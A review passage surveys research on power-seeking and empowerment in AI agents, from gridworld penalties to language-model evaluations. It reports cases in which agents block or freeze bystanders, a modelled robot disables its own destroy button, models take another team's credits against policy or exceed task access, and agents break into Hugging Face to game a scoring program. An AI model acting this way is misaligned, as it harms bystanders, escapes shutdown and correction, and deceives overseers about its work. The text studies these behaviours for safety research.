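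A cruder penalty on every cell that differed from its starting state led to fewer side effects in two of the four tasks. But when yellow cells appeared at random, the agent trained with that penalty wandered and usually earned no reward.

The main comparison tested agents in the same environments where they had trained, and a learned penalty cannot prevent serious mistakes while the agent is still learning. The penalty's weight, λ, also has to be chosen carefully, because the agent stopped moving when the researchers raised it far enough. In his 2022 dissertation, Turner presents AUP as a way to reduce an agent's impact and says that he has no approach that reliably prevents power-seeking.

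*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* points out that AUP has a more basic limitation because it preserves the agent's abilities, not people's. Preserving one often preserves the other, since neither the agent nor people can use a broken machine. But the penalty is small for any action the agent can easily undo. If a robot can easily lock and unlock a door, locking it hardly changes what the robot can attain, even if a person is locked behind it.

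### Limiting what one agent can do to another

*The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Dennis, 2023) defines power as something one agent has over another. It focuses on teams that work well until one member fails. For example, assembly-line workers may produce more than workers who each make whole products, but any one of them can stop the line.

The power of agent j over agent i in a given state is

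(i's expected reward if everyone follows their policies) − (i's expected reward if j first makes the single worst move for i).

After that one move, j returns to its usual policy. Each agent then maximises its task reward minus λ times the power that others have over it, summed over the states it visits. In one small game, a player can choose a risky move, which earns 3 unless the other player reduces it to 0, or a safe move, which always earns 2. The other player has a power of 3 over a player who takes the risk, so the risky move is worth 3 − 3λ and the safe move is worth 2. The player prefers the safe move once λ exceeds one third.

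The agents apply the same trade-off in states they reach only if somebody has already misbehaved. Otherwise, a team that had avoided assembly lines would start forming them as soon as one member failed, because each agent would assume that nothing else could go wrong.

Li and Dennis trained agents in two ways. One subtracts the power term from the reward at every step. The other makes a partner commit random acts of sabotage, with probability λ at each step. They prove that each policy's value under the power-regularised objective matches its value in a game where an adversary may take over a partner for a single step.

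They tested both methods in a simulated kitchen based on the video game Overcooked. One cook can reach only onions and the other only tomatoes. Each soup needs three of one ingredient. The cooks share a pot nearby, and each also has a private pot further away. If one uses the shared pot and the other a private one, they make nine soups in the time available. If both use their private pots, they make eight. The shared pot is faster, but one cook can spoil the other's soup by adding the wrong ingredient. In a second version, the pots are test tubes, and mixing the wrong chemicals causes an explosion, which carries a penalty of 100,000. The table gives averages, mostly over five runs, with power summed over each run.

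| Version and training method | Task reward | Power over first cook | Power over second cook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, task reward only | 104.9 | 217 | 204 |
| Kitchen, random sabotage | 94.2 | 118 | 71 |
| Kitchen, power penalty | 94.4 | 86 | 77 |
| Explosion, task reward only | 104.7 | 139,950 | 242,364 |
| Explosion, random sabotage | 105.0 | 297,351 | 78,370 |
| Explosion, power penalty | 94.2 | 138 | 132 |

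The power penalty lowered the task reward by about a tenth in both versions of the kitchen. It reduced power by about 60% in the ordinary kitchen and almost eliminated it in the explosive one. Random sabotage made little difference to total power in the explosive kitchen, where agents seldom met a saboteur during training because λ was only 0.0001.

These agents do not need to know what their partners want. For example, a cook that uses a private pot is protected if its partner breaks down, is attacked or acquires a different goal. This is the right kind of protection for a person working with an AI system whose objective nobody can verify.

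However, under this definition, a partner that needs two hostile moves in a row to do any damage may have no measured power. Li and Dennis leave longer deviations for later work. The penalty method also needs a simulator it can reset to try alternative moves, and their experiments covered only agents with identical rewards.

Each agent reduces the power that others have over it, so an AI system trained this way alongside people would have a reason to reduce their power over its reward, which could include their ability to correct it. To protect people, a developer would have to penalise the system's power over them instead.

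### Increasing a person's options without inferring their goal

An assistant could also try to leave a person with as many options as possible, regardless of the person's goals. Empowerment, the information that a person's actions carry about later states, is a natural measure of those options but is hard to compute in large environments. Researchers have therefore looked for substitutes that an assistant can estimate as it learns.

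Du and colleagues introduced a substitute for empowerment in 2020, in a method called Assistance via Empowerment. As Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) describe it in *When Empowerment Disempowers*, the assistant repeatedly simulates the person moving at random for a fixed number of steps and measures the variance of the states in which the person ends up. A person in a locked cupboard always ends up in much the same place, so the variance is low, and opening the door raises it. Franzmeyer and colleagues proposed two other substitutes in 2022: the number of different states the person can reach, and the entropy of the final state, which measures how unpredictable that state is.

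All three are easier to calculate than empowerment, but they do not measure whether the person's own actions determine the outcome. For example, if a person is in the hall of the three-room building, with B and C two metres apart, none of the three distinguishes between the person's move determining which room they enter and a coin toss determining it.

| Measure, for a person who moves at random | Person's move decides | Coin decides |
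|---|---|---|
| Information between action and final state | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Variance of final position | 1 | 1 |
| Number of final states | 2 | 2 |
| Entropy of final state | 1 bit | 1 bit |

An assistant that maximised any of the last three measures could raise its score by pushing people in random directions. The variance also depends on the distance between places. If a person is equally likely to end up in each room, two rooms four metres apart score 4, while three rooms in a row, each one metre from the next, score only 0.67, although they offer more choice.

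Myers and colleagues returned to empowerment in 2024. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* says that they approximate it by contrastive learning. This technique generally trains a network to distinguish pairs that occurred together, such as an action and a later state, from shuffled pairs. If a person's actions make no difference to the future, the real and shuffled pairs look alike and the network can do no better than chance. The more easily it can separate them, the more information the actions carry about the future. The network learns this from examples, so nobody has to list the possible states or specify the person's goal.

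Yang and colleagues call this information effective empowerment. It depends on what the person tends to do, whereas the original definition uses the distribution of actions that maximizes the information. This makes it easier to learn from behaviour, but habit also affects the result. A person who could open both doors but always opens the same one has an effective empowerment of 0.

Heitzig and Potham trained a robot to increase a person's goal-attainment power. In their small gridworld, a locked door stands between the person and a green square the person wants to reach. The robot has no information about the green square, and its objective treats every open cell as a possible goal. It first learns how the person would act under each goal. It then learns a policy that increases the person's power over the long run, with both discount factors at 0.99. In all five training runs, the robot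 fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way so the person could pass. The largest increases in power came from actions that gave the person access to new cells, so the robot learned the earlier steps that made those actions possible.

This is good evidence that an assistant can be useful without a model of what a person wants. But the case was favourable, because the only person present had no use for a locked door and the robot never had to choose whom to help.

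### Helping one person at another's expense

Yang and colleagues built a set of gridworlds called Disempower-Grid to study that choice. Each contains an assistant, a user it is supposed to help, and a bystander. The user and the bystander each earn a reward for reaching a goal, in some cases after touching a key. Both can stand on the goal square at once, so they do not compete, but they cannot walk through each other.

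The two simulated people learned first and the assistant second, much as in Harris's calculations. The assistant could not observe anyone's goal. Its reward was either the user's empowerment, estimated as if the user moved at random, or one of the three substitutes above. Yang and colleagues tried all four measures in four environments that gave the assistant different abilities, and compared the results with those of an assistant that acted at random.

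| What the assistant can do | What happened |
|---|---|
| Walk around, push and pull boxes | It pushed a box into a hallway and blocked the bystander's way out |
| Walk around, push boxes only | It helped the user less and harmed the bystander about as much |
| Move any box, without being present in the grid | It again reduced the bystander's empowerment |
| Move any box, and freeze the bystander for four steps | It learned to freeze the bystander more and more often |

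In every environment, and for all four measures, the assistant significantly reduced the bystander's influence while raising the user's.

In the first environment, the assistant could have stepped aside and helped the user just as much, but blocking the bystander didn't reduce its reward, so it had no reason to pull the box back. The freezing is more troubling because the assistant kept choosing it, even though it wasn't rewarded for harming the bystander. A frozen bystander probably gets in the user's way less often, which would be enough to make freezing worthwhile.

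Yang and colleagues then made 110 versions of the first environment by moving the key and the goals. The assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In the other four, a goal in the hallway kept the assistant from pushing the box across. This figure is weak evidence of how common the problem is in general, because the walls, boxes and starting positions were the same in all 110 versions, and the researchers had designed that layout to include a bottleneck and to start the user trapped in a corner. Moving the goals was also a mild change, since the assistant's reward did not depend on them. The harm did not come from a conflict between the two people's goals, because it persisted whether these were the same or different.

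The obvious fix is to reward the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment. Yang and colleagues expected this to be insufficient, but it worked better than they predicted. In the 106 layouts where the first assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one raised the bystander's empowerment in about half. (The main text gives 52%, but the appendix lists 51 layouts, or 48%.) In those layouts, the bystander's empowerment was 2.08% higher than with a random assistant. In the rest, it was 0.59% lower, a difference that was not statistically significant.

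Across the 106 layouts, protecting the bystander significantly lowered the user's reward and significantly raised the bystander's, compared with an assistant that served the user alone. In the original layout, both were still better off than with a random assistant. Whether the user's loss counts as a failure depends on what one expects of an assistant. A hospital robot that helps a nurse slightly less because it avoids blocking patients' way is probably a better robot, but a nurse who gets little help may stop using it.

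Yang and colleagues note that the method would also be hard to extend to many bystanders, because the assistant must know which actions each of them can take. They conclude more broadly that an objective can be misaligned even if it assumes nothing about anyone's goals. This one still involved a choice about whose options matter, because it left out the bystander.

### Weighing people's power against each other

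A sum lets one person's gain in power make up for another's loss. Heitzig and Potham's aggregate limits this by giving extra weight to people with little power. Suppose blocking a hallway would give the user 4 bits of power and the bystander 0, while leaving it open would give them 2 and 1. The sum is higher with the hallway blocked, at 4 compared with 3. With ξ at 1, the aggregate is −0.09 with the hallway blocked and 0.42 with it open, so a robot that maximised the aggregate would leave it open.

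However, it would not restore the user's priority. Once the hallway is open, two more bits for the user would raise the aggregate to 0.83, while one more bit for the bystander would raise it to 1. The robot would therefore help the bystander first, even if the user had bought the robot. The Disempower-Grid results suggest that users of such a robot would lose some of its help.

No training experiment seems to have tested how a robot weighs one person's power against another's. The key-and-door experiment could not, because it had only one person. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, from August 2026, calls for trials with real people and for independent attempts to make the approach fail. It also announces a companion paper on estimating the measures in large environments and testing them empirically, but that paper does not appear to have been published as of October 2026.

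For now, the evidence about how such a robot would behave comes mostly from calculations in very simple models. In one, a person giving a robot orders picks the wrong option 10% of the time and has a discount factor of 0.99. If the robot obeys the first order, the person's capability for their intended goal is 0.89. If it asks for confirmation once, this rises to 0.96. A second request would lower it very slightly, because the extra delay and the chance of a mistaken refusal outweigh the benefit of catching more errors. An impatient robot that maximised this person's power would therefore ask once and then obey. Maximising empowerment instead would give the robot no reason to ask, because empowerment does not account for human error.

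Another calculation gives the person a button that pauses the robot and a button that destroys it. For most parameter values, the robot leaves the pause button working, unless it expects the person to use it too often or to lose too much help during the pauses. But it usually disables the destroy button, because destroying the robot would end its help for good. The person then could not get rid of the robot, even though it would be doing what its designers had rewarded.

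Protecting a person's power is therefore different from sharing the person's objective. Training experiments can show that an agent does good or harm by a chosen measure of power in the environments tested. They cannot even establish that the agent pursues that measure. The robot that fetched the key may have learned to increase the person's power, or it may have learned to fetch keys and open doors, since both would produce the same behavior in that gridworld. To tell which it learned, an experimenter would need to test the robot in a building where unlocking the door leaves the person with fewer places to go.

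## Behavioural tests of language models

Researchers can calculate each agent's power in a small gridworld, but not the power of a language model working on a computer, because there are too many possible states to list and no one can extract a reward function that describes the model's goals. Most researchers who study power-seeking in language models therefore put a model in a situation and count how often it does something that a judge classifies as power-seeking, such as resisting shutdown. This count depends on both what the model pursues and what it can do, and it does not estimate POWER.

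### Training on answers that a program can check

If optimisation steadily made systems more inclined to seek power, that inclination should grow during reinforcement learning. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) looked for this trend in OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model whose developers released copies saved at many points during training.

After its initial training, the model went through three further stages. In supervised fine-tuning, it learned to imitate example answers. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), it learned from pairs of answers with one marked as better. In the last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it attempted problems in subjects such as mathematics and coding, and a program checked each answer, for instance by comparing it with the known solution or running the code against tests.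 Training then made the model more likely to give answers that passed the check.

Alparslan and colleagues gave 16 saved copies of the model the same 76 prompts from InstrumentalEval, a test published in 2025. The prompts cover six kinds of behaviour: evading shutdown, hacking, self-copying, hiding unwanted behaviour, appearing aligned for strategic reasons, and deception. In one prompt, the model is organising a climate conference that sceptics may disrupt, and it has to describe its plans, including any steps that people might not notice. The model has no tools and only writes a reply. GPT-4o scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how clearly it showed the behaviour. The instrumental rate is the share of replies that scored at least 0.5. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored the same replies as a check.

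| Point in training | Instrumental rate | Replies on which the two judges agreed |
|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 25.0% | 75% |
| After DPO, just before RLVR | 38.2% | 64% |
| RLVR step 175 | 34.2% | 66% |
| RLVR step 200 | 46.1% | 55% |
| RLVR step 275 | 38.2% | 62% |
| RLVR step 800 | 22.4% | 78% |
| End of RLVR | 11.8% | 88% |

Alparslan and colleagues describe this as an early rise followed by a decline. The decline is much better supported than the rise. Most of the increase from 25.0% to 46.1% happened during DPO, before reinforcement learning began. For the first 450 steps of RLVR, the rate fluctuated between 34% and 46%. At the peak, at step 200, only six more prompts drew an instrumental reply than after DPO, and the judges agreed on little more than half of the replies at that step. By the end of training, the number of prompts that drew an instrumental reply had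 fallen from 29 after DPO to 9. The average score fell less steeply, from 0.39 to 0.22, so the cut-off at 0.5 makes the change look larger than it was.

In a version of the model with 32 billion parameters, over four times as many, the rate fell from 35.5% after supervised fine-tuning to 22.4% at the end of training. The researchers call this result preliminary. They did not test the model between those two points, so the result supports the overall drop but cannot show whether the rate rose first.

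The tone of the prompts does not seem to explain the drop. Every copy of the model received the same prompts, and differences in framing accounted for about 15% of the variation in scores. Reply length is a more serious concern, because the researchers cut replies off at 1,024 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and reasoning models often write more than that. If the later copies reasoned for longer, the judge may have received fewer finished plans.

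These results are evidence against the claim that optimisation steadily increases power-seeking, at least for this model and this test, but not against the power-seeking theorems. The theorems concern agents whose rewards depend on what happens in an environment where some choices leave more options open. A program that checks a mathematical answer gives the same reward whether or not the model is later shut down, so acquiring resources or avoiding shutdown does not increase the model's reward. Alparslan and colleagues suggest a similar explanation. Training on long tasks, where continued operation or wider access increases a model's reward, would be a better test of the theorems.

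Training may have made the model less inclined to scheme, or only less likely to write about scheming, so the drop does not show that the model's goals changed, either. This uncertainty matters most for the prompts about appearing aligned for strategic reasons, because a model that had become better at appearing aligned would also get a lower score.

### Counting actions instead of words

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, gave models real tools and checked how they used them. In one task, a model has to keep a budget shortfall from slowing down a cloud service. It can cut the service's costs and request an extension, or take credits from another team without the approval that company policy requires. A program inspects the system afterwards to check whether the model took the credits without approval.

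The researchers ran each of ten models three times on eight versions of seven such tasks, or 1,680 runs in total. The models took the shortcut in 86 runs (5.1%), and two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these. The table gives the rate for six of the eight versions, each based on 210 runs.

| Version of the task | Runs in which the model took the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route works | 1.9% |
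| Same, but success is described as critical | 1.9% |
| Same, but the policy is vague | 6.7% |
| Shortcut allowed and useful | 8.1% |
| Shortcut allowed but useless | 0.5% |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 17.6% |

The two versions in which the policy allows the shortcut come closest to testing whether the models take it as a means to an end. The models almost stopped taking the shortcut when it no longer helped, even though it was still allowed. This is fairly good evidence that usefulness matters. But instrumental convergence is a claim about agents with many different goals, and each of these tasks has only one. To test for convergence, researchers would have to vary the assigned goal in the same situation and see whether models still took the credits.

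A model that takes the shortcut may also be pursuing just what the user asked for. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues reviewed the transcripts and found 83 runs in which the model had clearly used the shortcut to complete its task. In 74 of these, it had tried the official route first. When the official route was blocked in the budget task, GLM-5.1 took another team's credits, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. Both were trying to complete the task, but only GPT-5.5 treated the policy as a limit on how to do it. A description of a model's objective has to include such limits, which cannot be inferred from the assigned task alone.

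*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) tested whether language models acquire more access or control than a task requires. Seven models administered a Linux computer, and one of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, also served as the judge. The judge flagged 51 of 2,800 tasks, or 1.8%, and human reviewers agreed with 40 of these flags. After correction for the judge's errors, the rates for individual models ranged from 0 to 5.6%.

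Capability affected these rates in both directions. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, partly because it tended to finish a task, see the name of the next one in the queue, and start on it with instructions it had made up. Azarm and colleagues consider some of its flagged behaviour a failure of capability rather than a strategy. Grok 4 Fast had a rate of 0, but it gave up on hard tasks after four or five attempts and completed at most 43% of its tasks under each of the four sets of instructions. Like the agent that can't open the right-hand door, it may not have got far enough to misbehave.

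Azarm and colleagues also sent the models a genuine security alert, with the correct code, telling them to abandon their work. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70% of these alerts, on the grounds that somebody had stolen the code and was trying to manipulate it. An operator would want a model to ignore a forged order, so these refusals are consistent with a model that has the intended objective but mistakenly believes the alert is forged. The researchers recorded them separately from power-seeking, but a test that counted every refusal to stop as self-preservation would have given this model a very high rate.

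The rates from these three evaluations can't be ranked against each other. InstrumentalEval counts what models write in reply to leading prompts, *Instrumental Choices* counts particular shortcuts, some of which the policy allowed, and *SysAdmin* counts actions beyond what a task needed.

### Finding out what the user wants

A model can also do the wrong thing because it has misunderstood the request. In *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, Dai, He and colleagues (2026) measured how well models identify a user's task before starting it. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is an MDP in which the agent cannot see the whole state. Here the user's real task is hidden, and the assistant sees only the conversation.

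A second language model plays the user. It knows the real task, such as buying a particular toy excavator, but opens with a vague request like "I need something to keep him busy". The assistant can ask questions for up to 15 turns and decides when to stop asking and begin. After each turn, the researchers have it rank 15 possible tasks in a separate conversation, so that the list does not give the answer away. Their measure, CommitRank, uses the ranking at the moment the assistant decides to begin:

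CommitRank = 1 − (position of the real task − 1)/14.

It is 1 if the real task comes first, 0.5 if it comes eighth and 0 if it comes last.

The 14 models scored similarly on shopping tasks when the request was complete, between 81% and 88%. With vague requests, their average CommitRank ranged from 0.28 to 0.81. On average, they ranked the right product first only 22% of the time.

Both ends of this range are uncertain. Dai and colleagues also report a reward, calculated as 1.5 times CommitRank minus 0.02 per turn, and the best model's reward on vague shopping requests was 0.81. With at most 15 turns, its CommitRank cannot have been above 0.74. The 0.81 reported as its CommitRank may therefore be the reward, entered by mistake. If so, the models would differ by a factor of between 2 and 2.6.

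Qwen3.5-9B had the lowest average reward, 0.28, which is surprising because a random ranking would average 0.5. It ranked the right product first 16% of the time, more than twice as often as chance, so it must have put the product near the bottom in most other cases. It may have left products out of its rankings, in which case its score partly reflects how well it follows instructions for ranking.

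The models differed much more in capability on the other two kinds of task, professional assignments and command-line tasks. Capability explained 43% of the variance in CommitRank between models on the professional assignments and 50% on the command-line tasks. A component unrelated to capability explained 39% on each. Models that were good at identifying one kind of task also tended to be good at identifying the others, even after the researchers controlled for capability.

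These results are useful evidence that identifying a task and carrying it out are different skills, though they are based on only 14 models. For the professional assignments, the separate component narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The capability scores for both kinds of task came from a public leaderboard, so some of the separate component may come from differences between the leaderboard's test conditions and the study's.

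Identifying the task still takes skill, and success seems to depend mainly on asking good questions. In a small comparison with 50 people and five products, where requests were more detailed, people identified the right product 48% of the time and the best model did so 37% of the time. When models read people's conversations, their median success rose from about 25% to 49.5%. Reinforcement learning that rewarded Qwen3.5-9B for identifying the product raised its success on vague shopping requests from 15% to 24% and reduced the share of cases in which it was confidently wrong from 53% to 19%.

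CommitRank measures how well a model identifies what a person wants, not whether the model pursues it. Suppose a person asks a robot in the three-room building to take them somewhere nice, and means room C. A robot that asks good questions and ranks C first has a CommitRank of 1 even if it then carries the person to B, while a robot that ranks C last has a CommitRank of 0 even if it would take them to C once it knew that was what they meant. The measure can show that a harmful action came from a misunderstanding, but a high score is no evidence that the model will act on what it has understood.

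### Estimating empowerment from transcripts

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, do estimate a formal quantity. They use effective empowerment, the information that an agent's usual actions carry about later states:

average of log [P(later state | current state, action) / P(later state | current state)].

Counting how often each state follows each action does not work with text, because the same situation can be described in many ways. Their method, EELMA, has four steps:

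1. Collect transcripts of an agent working on many tasks.
2. From each transcript, take what the agent saw, what it did next, and what it saw some random number of steps later.
3. Convert these texts into lists of numbers, so that different descriptions of the same situation end up close together.
4. Use contrastive learning to train networks to recognise the real later observation, once with knowledge of the action and once without it. The average difference between the two scores estimates the empowerment.

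In two text games small enough to calculate empowerment directly, the estimates followed the true values closely, with rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94. The measure also responded to changes that affect an agent's ability. When the researchers removed the instruction to reason before acting, empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in a grid game and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle.

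Song and colleagues propose empowerment as a stand-in for general capability. Among four models browsing simulated websites, empowerment correlated with task reward on three of the four kinds of site, at 0.83 to 0.94. On the fourth, a shop, the two were unrelated, perhaps because the tasks depended more on reasoning about prices than on reaching the right page. With all the sites pooled, the correlation was only 0.39.

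In a customer-service test, empowerment on airline tasks increased with size across three Qwen models (0.59, 0.71 and 0.74). On retail tasks, where all three failed at least 93% of the time, the order reversed. The smaller models made up many invalid commands and got a variety of error messages, which the method counted as influence over the future. In the browsing test, the largest of these Qwen models scored well on a copy of Reddit partly because it left the test site in 40% of its runs and browsed the real internet. These failures matter for safety monitoring because a high score may come from harmless errors or from an agent going where it should not.

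Empowerment does not measure intent. Suppose an agent at the start of the three-room building is told to go to A, B or C equally often, and always obeys. Its first move carries 0.92 bits of information about the final room, and its move in the hall carries 1 bit. An agent that goes to B when told to go to C, and to C when told to go to B, gets the same values. An agent that can't open the right-hand door gets 0. So does a capable agent that ignores its instructions and always goes to C, because it never varies its behaviour. A low value may therefore mean that an agent lacks ability or that it always pursues a single goal.

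Song and colleagues also tested whether the method could flag moments when an agent gains access. They removed the automatic login from a shop's administration site, so agents had to find the username and password on another page. GPT-4o logged in on 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid login details scored 0.27 bits on average, while invalid attempts scored −0.09. True information can't be negative, so the negative score shows that the estimates are imprecise. A monitor could use a jump in the score to find important actions without a list of what to look for. But these agents had to log in to do their assigned work, and an agent that logged in to steal customer data could produce the same jump.

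### One intrusion and several motives

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a set of cybersecurity exercises broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI first said that the models were trying to get solutions to the exercises, according to iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating*.

A later investigation came to a different conclusion. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and written reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents' main aim seemed to be to understand how the scoring program worked. Many had been given impossible exercises, so they were looking for a way to make the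 program pass them anyway.

About 700 agents took part, for differing stated reasons. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that the most common was to learn about the scorer, while other agents wanted solutions to particular exercises, or login details and computing resources that the group could share. Access to Hugging Face was useful for all of these purposes, as the theorems lead one to expect of positions that offer many options. The investigators therefore needed the agents' reasoning, not just the fact of the break-in, to tell these motives apart.

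Even a correct account of these motives would not identify a terminal goal. An agent may want to understand the scorer to pass its exercise, but it may also want to help the other agents, and METR found that the agents were generally inclined to help their peers. These goals led to the same behaviour in July but could lead to different behaviour if helping other agents meant failing one's own task. Some agents did risk their own exercises to gather information for the group, which is hard to explain if each cared only about its own score.

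This evidence has its own limits. The investigators had over a thousand very long transcripts and left much of the reading to AI systems they describe as often unreliable. They could not run new tests on the main model involved. An agent's written reasoning also may not reflect what caused its actions. Their investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and to have the most serious ones investigated for the agents' motives and the training conditions that produced them.
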